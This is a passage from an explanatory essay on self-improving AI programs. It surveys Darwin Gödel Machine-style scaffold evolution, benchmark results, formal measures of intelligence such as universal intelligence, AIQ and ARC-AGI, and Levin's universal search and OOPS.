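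Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Without the archive, each working agent replaced the one before, and the best SWE-bench score was 23.0%. Always building on the top scorer gave 39.7%. A third version kept adding new agents to the archive but had the seed write every change, and it reached 39.0%. This third version was weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms, but it still achieved 19 of the 30 points.

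The other 11 points are evidence that better agents make better generators, but the full version also cost more to run. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either the version with a fixed generator or the one without an archive. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% on the subset with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. There was only one full run on SWE-bench.

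Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the seed's scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, beating the seed by little more than one percentage point with two other models. The best SWE-bench agent only matched OpenHands, an existing open-source agent built by people, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same version of Claude.

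### Letting the program edit how it proposes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not modify one part of its generator, the procedure that turned failures into suggestions. People had written that procedure for programming. An agent that gets better at coding probably also gets better at editing itself, but this may not be true of an agent that gets better at judging research papers.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into a single program that could edit both. It kept the archive and the fixed rules for choosing parents and scoring agents. The system's score on the Polyglot subset rose from 14% to 34%, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38%, without a procedure designed for coding.

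The more informative tests were outside programming. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. Agents practised by writing formulas for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 rounds.

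| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed generator | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the contrast. The seed scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. If half the papers in the test had been accepted, guessing in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so an editable generator did about as well as one that people had adapted to the job.

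Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the generator more directly with a transfer experiment. They froze generators that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, then gave them 50 rounds to produce agents that could grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. Transferring only the part that proposes changes raised the test score by 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the part that does the task and a median gain of zero for the original generator. The researchers credit much of the transfer to two features the evolved generators had added: a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had helped.

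This is some of the best evidence so far that selection can produce a program that is better at improving programs in general. But the original grader had also failed on format, which may have made the first gains easy for any generator that kept track of its results. When the generators had 200 rounds and could keep changing, the evolved ones reached 0.640 and the original 0.610, so the head start had nearly disappeared and the remaining difference could be chance. The paper explicitly does not claim self-accelerating improvement.

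### Later results, and where the gains level off

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest later scores. Earlier systems usually showed the generator one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The comparison is meant to help the generator tell a real weakness in the code from an accident of one task.

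The new system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Its score on a Polyglot subset rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with 200 task evaluations and 24 rounds of self-editing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the success of their descendants, reached 77.9% on the same budget. The new system reached 74.6% without comparisons between agents and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks.

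Starting from 68.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. The difference between their final scores is three tasks, and Liu and colleagues note that they could do only a few repeat runs. On harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%. With the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same scaffold solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark.

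Other successors vary the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combine lessons from separate branches, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation.

High benchmark scores don't show how much a scaffold can improve a fixed model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, play text games, rewrite its scaffold and revise its strategy for rewriting. The average score over five games rose from 18.9 to 33.1 when the rewriting strategy was fixed, and to 41.4 when the model could revise it. The largest gain usually came in the first of five rounds. In Crafter, the score peaked in the fourth round and fell in the fifth. In NetHack, where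 the model initially made almost no progress, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.2 out of 100.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents with fixed weights, where edits get smaller and quality stops rising. The paper describes such a system as "a bounded editor, not a runaway process", but acknowledges that its data cannot prove the weights set the limit. A decisive experiment would hold one model fixed at scale while varying the scaffold widely.

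Some reported gains may also have little to do with better design. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 21 cases in which evolving a scaffold had clearly raised the score. On average, 54% of the gain came from fitting peculiarities of the benchmark and 14% from using more computation per task. In all five SWE-bench cases, though, at least 54% of the gain remained after correcting for both effects. Even so, two of those five scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

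*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolving a scaffold with simply repeating the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, each method had a budget of five. When the methods could use the benchmark's tests, five independent attempts scored 82.0% and an evolved scaffold scored 69.7%. This favored repetition, because the tests could pick out a correct attempt. Without the tests, repetition still scored higher, at 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the evolved scaffold and 68.2% for the original one. Evolution did better in long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, it beat repeated refinement of the answer by 80%.

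A system can avoid this limit by also changing the weights. In *SIA* (2026), each step either rewrites the scaffold or trains the model that does the task. But the model that proposes those steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stays the same, so most of the generator still doesn't change.

### AI research at the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories do replace the model, by training a new one with AI's help. By late 2026, AI was writing most of their code and doing a growing share of their research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the best public models succeeded half the time on its newer and harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried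 them.

However, AI had not taken over the whole process. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who follows the field closely, predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. This larger loop improves the weights, which most of the experiments above leave unchanged. But people still take part in it, and every new model is built from human data as well as with its predecessor's help.

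### Does the loop do the work, or the knowledge in the seed?

A supporter of the 2007 proposal can point out that its second half works. Programs write programs, a test sorts them, and the better ones go on to write more. Nobody has to prove that a change will help or design it by hand. The history of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent includes two drops in score, so useful intermediate programs exist even when scores don't rise steadily. The transfer experiment with Hyperagents supports the most doubtful step, that choosing programs by their task scores can also produce better generators. This argument assumes nothing about where the first generator came from.

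However, much of the gain appears even when the generator never improves. With a fixed generator, the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved 63% of the full system's gain on SWE-bench and 58% on the Polyglot subset. The figure was also 63% for Zhou's games, and for Hyperagents it was 49% on robot rewards and zero on paper review. A fixed generator that produces half or more of the gain must already contain a lot of knowledge about programming.

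The small number of candidates also makes it clear that the successful edits came almost entirely from the model's knowledge. The Mendel Gödel Machine made 24 edits in a run and the Darwin Gödel Machine 80. Eighty random guesses are enough, on average, to get about 6.3 particular bits right. One character of Python carries about 6.6 bits if all 95 printable characters are equally likely, so a random generator with 80 tries could expect to get less than one particular character right. Some of the successful edits ran to dozens of lines. Many different edits would have helped, so the real odds are less extreme, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

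Stronger models also gain more from the same setup. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 by building a scaffold for itself, but the largest gains required a stronger model to build the scaffold. All these comparisons are between models that already know a great deal, so a loop that starts from random programs might, in principle, still acquire the same knowledge slowly. *AutoML-Zero*, which evolved a learning rule from random code, is better evidence for this than any system described here, but its search needed vastly more candidates to solve much simpler problems.

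The evidence therefore suggests that the seed's knowledge is the main cause and that the loop makes a real but smaller contribution. A direct test would keep the archive, the tasks and the number of candidates the same, and vary only the source of the edits, from random changes through weak models to strong ones. The Self-Taught Optimizer includes a small version of this comparison. Its loop improved with GPT-4 but deteriorated with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 could already write working programs. The 2007 rule of promoting a candidate only if it scores higher might have prevented the decline, but it would not have supplied better candidates, and a random seed starts far below GPT-3.5.

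## Writing a test of intelligence that a program can sit

A random seed starts out far less capable than any trained model, so the loop needs a test that works on programs that do almost nothing. The test also has to run without people, because a judge who spent one minute on each candidate would need 19 years to get through 10⁷ of them, the average number that random search tried before finding an acceptable program for linear regression.

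The test has to distinguish pure noise from a program that does slightly better, or the first promotions will be due to chance. The maximum score also limits how far selection can go. On the toy test of twenty sequences, the run ends when a program scores 20, because no later candidate can beat it.

Finally, the test has to cover many kinds of problem. The blogger warned that too simple a test would produce an AI that could do nothing but pass the test. Something similar happened in *AutoML-Zero*, where the search produced code containing one teacher's weights when it had only that teacher to imitate.

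### Prediction, planning and compression

The blogger defined intelligence as prediction, planning and pattern recognition, and regarded the three as more or less the same thing. Planning requires predicting which possible actions matter and what each will lead to, and prediction requires recognizing patterns.

Patterns also make compression possible. A black 1000 by 1000 picture with a white circle in the middle has a million pixels, but one sentence can describe it. The blogger suggested judging whether a program has spotted a pattern by how short a description it can give.

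If a program gives probability *q* to the digit that actually comes next, a compressor using its predictions can store that digit in log₂(1/*q*) bits. A program that gives four digits equal probability needs 2 bits per digit, or 40 bits for the answers to the twenty toy sequences. Another program might always give the right digit a 30% chance and one of the wrong digits 40%. If only its top guess counts, it scores 0 out of 20, which is worse than random guessing. Scored by compression, it does slightly better than equal odds, because it needs only about 35 bits.

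Under this kind of score, a program that gives the right digit zero probability receives an infinite penalty. Mixing 90% of the program's prediction with 10% of a uniform prediction avoids this by limiting the penalty for any digit to log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits.

Planning problems can also range widely in difficulty. The post's example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 30 discs is 1,073,741,823. A program that chooses among the legal moves at random finds the shortest solution half the time with one disc, once in 18 tries with two and once in 1,458 with three. The puzzle therefore starts easy and can be made harder without limit, and a computer can check every answer. But a short program written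 for this puzzle can solve it at any size without planning, so the test would have to present many different puzzles and give their rules as input.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A test writer has to choose which problems to include, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows why giving every possible problem equal weight would fail. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It applies to search methods that never try the same point twice. Any two such methods do equally well when their results are averaged equally over all possible problems.

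The same thing happens with prediction. There are 256 sequences of four digits from 0 to 3. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of each and must predict the fourth. Each of the four digits follows 0 1 2 in exactly one sequence, so any fixed guess is right once. The same is true of the other 63 openings. A program that repeats the third digit scores 64 out of 256, as does one that adds one to it (turning 3 into 0), and random guessing scores 64 on average.

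On a test like this one, the theorem implies that no program can do better than any other, which is the opposite of the 2007 post's claim that it implies there must always be scope for improvement. On a test that favours some problems, the theorem no longer guarantees a tie, but a perfect program may exist, as it does for twenty fixed sequences. Perhaps the blogger meant that every program has weaknesses. A program that beats chance on some of the 256 sequences must indeed do worse than chance on others, but fixing one weakness then creates another.

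A different argument comes closer to what the blogger wanted. Hibbard explains in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that Shane Legg proved no algorithm can learn to predict every sequence of bits that a computer can generate. An algorithm learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. The proof can use the same trick as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. For any predictor *P*, one can write a program that runs *P* and always prints the opposite of its prediction, so *P* gets every bit of that program's sequence wrong.

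Another predictor, *Q*, can predict this sequence for as long as the data match it and copy *P* after the first mismatch. *Q* then learns every sequence that *P* learns, plus this one. Since *P* could be any predictor, there is no best predictor, and every predictor can be improved in this sense.

However, *Q* gains only a single contrived sequence. Hibbard also points out that the difficulty comes only from sequences that take enormous computation to generate. In principle, one fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least from some point on. For *n* above 400, 2ⁿ is more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the universe could have performed in its history. The predictor would therefore learn any sequence our universe could produce, but it would take far too long to run.

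Neither argument makes endless progress likely in practice. The loop can stall if the generator is very unlikely to produce a better program, even when one exists.

The theorem is more useful as advice about designing the test. Selection favours programs that do well on the problems the test weights most heavily, so these should resemble the problems the finished program will have to solve. One common choice is to give more weight to simple problems, on the assumption that simple patterns are common in the world.

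### Universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter turned that choice into a formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected some 70 informal definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which here means the candidate sitting the test.
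- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and answers each one with an observation and a reward. The environment could be a chess game or a sequence to predict.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than one.
- *K*(μ) is the description length of the environment in bits.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent gets in that environment on average.
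- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of description length halves an environment's weight. An agent therefore gains most from doing well in simple environments, but every environment has some weight.

On the toy machine, the copier program (0231) guesses that the last digit will repeat, and the adder program (0123) guesses one more than the last digit. Suppose, for example, that only three environments exist. Each shows a sequence digit by digit and gives a total reward equal to the share of correct guesses over a long run.

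| Environment | Description length | Weight | Copier's reward | Adder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0 0 0 0 … | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting: 0 1 2 3 … | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the last two digits: 0 1 1 2 3 1 … | 8 | 1/256 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Sums wrap round to 0 after 3, so the last sequence repeats every six digits. The copier's universal intelligence is 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/256, or about 0.251. The adder's is 1/32 + 1/2 × 1/256, or about 0.033. The copier's score is more than seven times the adder's, although the adder does better in two of the three environments.

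The description lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the environments' programs. On the toy machine, an endless string of zeros takes two symbols (23) and counting takes three (213). If the print instruction added one before printing, counting would take two symbols (23) and a constant string would need five (11123).

Suppose a change like this swaps the first two lengths in the table, so that the counting environment has length 2 and the constant one has length 5. The ranking of the copier and the adder then reverses, although neither program has changed. The copier now gets 1/32 + 1/6 × 1/256, or about 0.032, and the adder gets 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/256, or about 0.252.

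Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable reference machine can make almost any agent look intelligent, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. For example, an environment can give the full reward to any agent that behaves exactly like a chosen agent, however stupid, and nothing to any other. If this environment's program is one bit long on the reference machine, the environment has a weight of 1/2. All the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2, so no agent that acts differently from the chosen one from the start can score higher.

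A builder does not choose the machine to favor a particular candidate, so the worst case need not arise. But the result does show that a score is meaningful only relative to the machine used. The builder should settle on the machine before the run, and ideally check the final program on another machine.

### Why nobody can calculate it

The measure includes infinitely many environments and sets no limit on how long each one runs. Even one environment's weight can be impossible to calculate, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including those that have run for a long time without producing the right output. Some of these may still produce it, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which.

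The agent with the highest possible score has the same problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines this agent, called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This is roughly the compact formula for intelligence hoped for in the 2007 post, but no computer can run it. Hutter also designed a version that can run, which does at least as well as any agent limited to *l* bits of program and *t* steps of computing per turn. Its own computing time per turn is on the order of *t* × 2ˡ, which for 100-bit programs is about 10³⁰ times *t*. Each extra bit doubles the computing time, as it does for random search.

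Several researchers tried to scale the theory down, but Legg wrote in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) that none of these attempts had yet produced a practical algorithm that the field's mainstream had adopted. The measure has proved easier to approximate as a test.

### Sampling random environments

The *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ, replaces the infinite sum with a random sample. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs, used each as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. They did not need to calculate weights, because random bits form any given short program more often than any given long one. An earlier test of sequence prediction, the C-test, calculated description lengths, which required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

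Legg and Veness wrote their environments in Brainfuck, the language that BFF extends, with an added instruction for random symbols. On each turn, the environment reads the agent's recent actions and prints an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit of 1,000 instructions per turn. Legg and Veness deleted pointless code and discarded any environment that never read its input or never wrote output.

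They ran the test on agents whose order of ability they thought they knew. The simplest acted at random. Another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and usually chose the action with the highest. Three versions of Q-learning also used observations, learning how well each action works in each situation. The most advanced agent, MC-AIXI, was a practical approximation of AIXI. After 100,000 turns in each environment, the scores were in the expected order, with the random agent at zero and MC-AIXI at the top.

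With fewer turns, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned more slowly, while the other agents kept their order. A loop that used a short version of this test would therefore select quick learners over programs that eventually learn more. The full version takes a lot of computation. In most of the tests, each agent faced 10,000 sampled environments, so at 100,000 turns per environment, a single score takes a billion turns.

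Changing the number of symbols, or the order of the reward and the observation, made no important difference to the results. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic reference machine, and acknowledged that others could give different rankings. They expected a simple machine to produce small logical and mathematical puzzles, like those in some IQ tests. A machine that resembled the real world would give a more relevant test but be much harder to build.

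AIQ suits the 2007 proposal because the same virtual machine could run both the candidates and the problems, but its treatment of noise prevents it from detecting any progress until a candidate's actions depend on its rewards. The first bit of every environment determines whether the sign of all the rewards is reversed, and each environment appears equally often both ways. A program that ignores its rewards behaves the same in both versions, so its results cancel out. Random agents therefore average zero, which gives the test a natural baseline, but so do the copier, if it copies only observations, and a program that always presses the same button.

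A program that repeats an action after a good reward and changes it after a bad one would probably score above zero. But even this program must remember its last action and choose whether to repeat it, which is a lot to expect from random code.

### Prediction contests and IQ tests

Testing plain sequence prediction takes less computation, because the environment does not have to react to the program. A test writer can generate unlimited sequences by running random programs, as the Generic Compression Benchmark does. Legg and Veness consider such tests incomplete, since a program that only watches a sequence never has to explore. But a nearly random program can get started on them more easily, because it can earn a little credit without using rewards.

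Hibbard proposed turning prediction into a contest. A predictor tries to guess each bit an evader produces, and the evader tries to produce bits the predictor won't guess. The contest has no fixed ceiling, because the opponents improve along with the programs. Noise is again the weak point. A player that chooses bits at random wins half the rounds against any opponent, so no opponent can beat the 2007 seed. A builder would need opponents that play with some pattern, at least at the start.

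In Hibbard's experiments, both players learned each other's habits with lookup tables, and the winner of a round got a larger table. One player usually ended up with all the memory, but more frequent random moves could prevent this. Such a contest partly measures which player has more computing resources, so the loop would have to give every candidate the same amount.

One alternative is to use human IQ tests, which have fixed answers and are meant to measure intelligence. However, a program can do well on them without being intelligent in any wider sense. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that Sanghi and Dowe tried IQ tests on simple programs in 2003, and that the programs got results similar to a person's.

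IQ tests work on people because those who are good at number series and similar puzzles also tend to be good at other mental tasks, but a program that is good at these puzzles may not be. The problem would be worse in the loop than in Sanghi and Dowe's experiment, because simple programs that pass the test are likely to be far more common in the search space than intelligent ones, so the loop would probably find a simple one first.

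A test can also have a sound mathematical basis and still rank people oddly. Legg and Veness mention a series of small interactive environments in which people did no better than basic Q-learning. They suspected that the patterns were simple but random, which suits an algorithm that keeps a table better than it suits people.

### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone does not show intelligence, because a designer can build it in and blind search with unlimited resources can solve any task. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now a series called ARC-AGI.

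Case and Danger describe the format of the first two versions of ARC-AGI in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks have the same rule, and the rules use only basic ideas such as counting and movement. People spend a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt. ARC-AGI-2 left out puzzles that brute force could solve, and its tasks usually combined at least two rules.

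ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number of actions, squared. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 100, so the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%.

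The best models have now almost exhausted all three versions. These are some of the scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which the organisers last updated on 20 November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
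| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% | not given |

The scaffold has a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the test's organisers, ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores with the standard scaffold of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. A loop that improves the scaffold around a fixed model can therefore raise its score a great deal on this test, but it has almost no room to improve once it has the better scaffold.

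Smaller systems have advanced quickly too. In the contest for programs that run offline on limited hardware, the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% for 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, in which agents write programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples. It scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes results at this level to a combination of many design and training choices.

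ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% by early September, so a program can get a near-perfect score on a test that looks hard within months of its release. The organisers do not regard this as proof of general intelligence. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The organisers are now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

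Part of the ceiling comes from the scoring formula. A forum user, momom2, objected that it penalises anything below human level and cannot measure anything above it, which makes it close to a pass mark. This is largely right about the top of the scale, since the total stops at 100%. The organisers had to compare the number of actions separately to show that GPT-6 Astra, with the better scaffold, used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Scores fall very fast below the baseline, but the scale there is not quite pass or fail, because taking twice as many actions as the baseline still earns 25%.

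### What a nearly random program would score

On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a nearly random program would almost certainly score zero. Each cell has ten possible colours, and only a completely correct grid counts. Even if the program printed a grid of the right size, a small 3×3 grid has 10⁹ possibilities, so the chance of success in the two allowed attempts is one in 500 million. A program that copies the input also scores zero, because the tasks require changing it.

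Random play can in principle get further in the games. ARC-AGI-3 has only seven basic actions, one of which restarts the level, although another lets the player select a point on the screen. ARC Prize found that random search could beat a few of the early games it tested, and planned to make later ones more resistant.

Suppose a random player finishes a level in 1,000 actions and a person needs 10. The random player scores (10/1000)², or 0.01%. A program that needs half as many actions as the random player scores 0.04%. Differences this small can't guide a search when chance also affects the scores. Mercury 3 Preview can solve more than half of ARC-AGI-2 and still scores only 0.17% on the games, so programs of very different ability can get nearly the same score at the bottom of the scale.

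A builder can give partial credit on the grid puzzles, as the AI company Imbue did in *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026). Its search starts with a program that returns the input unchanged, and a language model writes the changes. Most of a program's score depends on how many cells it gets right on the examples. Copying the input earns 0.2, getting every cell right earns 1.0, and no score can fall below zero. A small part of the score rewards simple code and signs that the rule will carry over to the test grids. With Kimi K2.5, an open model, the search raised the share of tasks solved from 12.1% to 34.0%.

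Imbue's scale still would not help a random seed much. Suppose copying the input gets 80% of the cells right and scores 0.2, and the score rises in a straight line to 0.9 at 100%, before the bonus for a perfect grid. Extended downward, that line reaches zero at about 74%. A grid of random colours gets about 10% of its cells right, so it would score nothing, as would a program that gets half of them right. The loop would have to find a program almost as good as copying by chance before it got any score at all.

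Scoring by the share of correct cells would fix this, but copying the input would then score 80% without any understanding of the rule, and a first attempt at the real rule might score less. That would make it hard to move away from copying through small random changes. Imbue partly deals with this by sometimes asking its language model for a completely new interpretation, which a random generator cannot provide.

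Case and Danger show that a program can make progress on these puzzles without a trained model. Their system, AlexNot, uses evolutionary search to find short programs that describe the examples accurately, which is a form of compression. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of one processor's time on each. This is good evidence that compression can guide a search, but people supplied the system's pattern-matchers for the basic ideas behind the puzzles, so it is not good evidence that the search could start from random programs.

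A loop that starts from random symbols would therefore do better to begin with sequence prediction, scored by compression, because predicting even slightly better than chance improves the score. The builder could generate the first sequences with very short programs and later ones with longer programs. The next tests could be environments that react to the candidate's actions, with ARC-AGI added only once candidates can solve some of its tasks.

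Making the test harder during a run also lowers every program's score. If the builder kept using the old record, a better candidate could fail to beat it only because the questions were harder. The builder would have to retest the current generator on the new version before comparing it with new candidates.

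## Sharing out running time and allowing for lucky scores

A loop that tests millions of candidates can run each of them only briefly. Two days after reporting the first run, the blogger wrote in *A fitness test of a fitness test* (2007) that a fast test measures only the very beginning of a program's performance curve, but the program has to keep performing well for many thousand times longer. The blogger wanted to measure something closer to order of growth, the computer science term for how fast a program's running time rises as its problems get larger.

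### How a short test picks the wrong program

Suppose two programs learn as they run. After *t* steps, program A scores 60*t*/(*t* + 100) out of 100, and program B scores 90*t*/(*t* + 10,000). A learns quickly but never gets past 60, while B starts slowly and approaches 90.

| Steps | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 59.4 | 45.0 |
| 100,000 | 59.9 | 81.8 |
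| 1,000,000 | 60.0 | 89.1 |

The curves cross at 19,700 steps, so any shorter test promotes A. MC-AIXI lost its lead in much the same way when Legg and Veness shortened their test.

The builder does not know where the curves cross, and a longer limit means testing fewer candidates. With the same computing budget, raising the limit from 1,000 to 20,000 steps cuts the number of candidates to a twentieth.

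### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to search among programs without choosing a step limit in advance. It gives short programs more time than long ones and keeps increasing the time each program gets.

The search works in rounds, and round *i* has a budget of 2ⁱ steps. Each program of *l* bits may use a share 2⁻ˡ of that budget, or 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. Programs whose share is less than one step don't run until a later round. If no program solves the problem, the budget doubles and the next round begins.

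| Budget for the round | 10-bit program | 20-bit program | 30-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1,024 steps | 1 step | none |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 1,048,576 steps | 1,024 steps | 1 step |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | about a billion steps | 1,048,576 steps | 1,024 steps |

The total cost follows from three facts. A round never exceeds its budget, provided the shares add up to no more than 1. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps succeeds in the first round where 2ⁱ is at least *t* × 2ˡ, and because budgets double, that round's budget is less than 2 × *t* × 2ˡ. All the earlier rounds together cost less than the last one. So

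total steps < 4 × *t* × 2ˡ.

For a program of 30 bits that needs 1,000 steps, *t* × 2ˡ is about 1.07 × 10¹². The search finishes running this program in the round with a budget of 2⁴⁰, after a total of at most 2.2 × 10¹² steps. At a million steps a second, that takes up to 25 days.

A random search through 30-bit programs with a limit of 1,000 steps would also need about 10¹² steps on average, if every draw used its full allowance. But its builder would have to know the program length and the step limit beforehand. Levin's method requires neither number and takes at most a few times as many steps. With this method, adding one bit to a program's length increases the search time as much as doubling its running time does. A 20-bit program that needs a million steps therefore takes about as long to find as a 30-bit program that needs a thousand.

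The shares add up to no more than 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. On the toy machine they add up to more than 1, because every string is valid and the programs of each length would use up the whole budget by themselves. A builder could instead give half the budget to programs of one symbol, a quarter to those of two, and so on. Each symbol would then count as three bits instead of two.

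For a given kind of problem, the factor 2ˡ doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The running time of Levin's search therefore has the same order of growth as that of the best program, which is the property the blogger wanted to select for. But the factor can be enormous, and for that reason Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, regarded the guarantee as something of an academic exercise. Levin joked that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite". Marcus Hutter later designed a search that also looks for proofs about how fast programs run. It brings the factor as close to 1 as one likes, but adds a fixed amount of running time that may also be enormous.

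Levin's search needs a problem with a clear pass mark, but the loop produces scores. The builder can turn scores into passes and failures by making the task "beat the current record". If the record were 60, program A would never pass, while program B would pass once its allowance exceeded 20,000 steps, however badly it had done in earlier rounds. If the record were 50, A would pass before B, so the method finds slow starters only when quick ones can't reach the target.

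### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's search starts over for every new problem. Schmidhuber extended it to a series of problems in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004). His method, OOPS, stores each successful program in memory that later programs can read but not change. When a new problem arrives, OOPS divides the time equally between two searches.

One search tries programs that begin with the latest successful program, and tests them only on the new problem. It can skip the old problems because instructions are added to a program one at a time, and only when it needs another to continue running. The stored program already solves the old problems without needing more instructions, so adding instructions to its end can't spoil those solutions.

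The other search tries new programs on all the problems so far. The new programs can call the stored programs, or copy and edit them. They can also change the probabilities of the next instructions in their own code, which redirects the search as it runs. If the old solutions are useless, dividing the time equally between the two searches wastes at most half of it.

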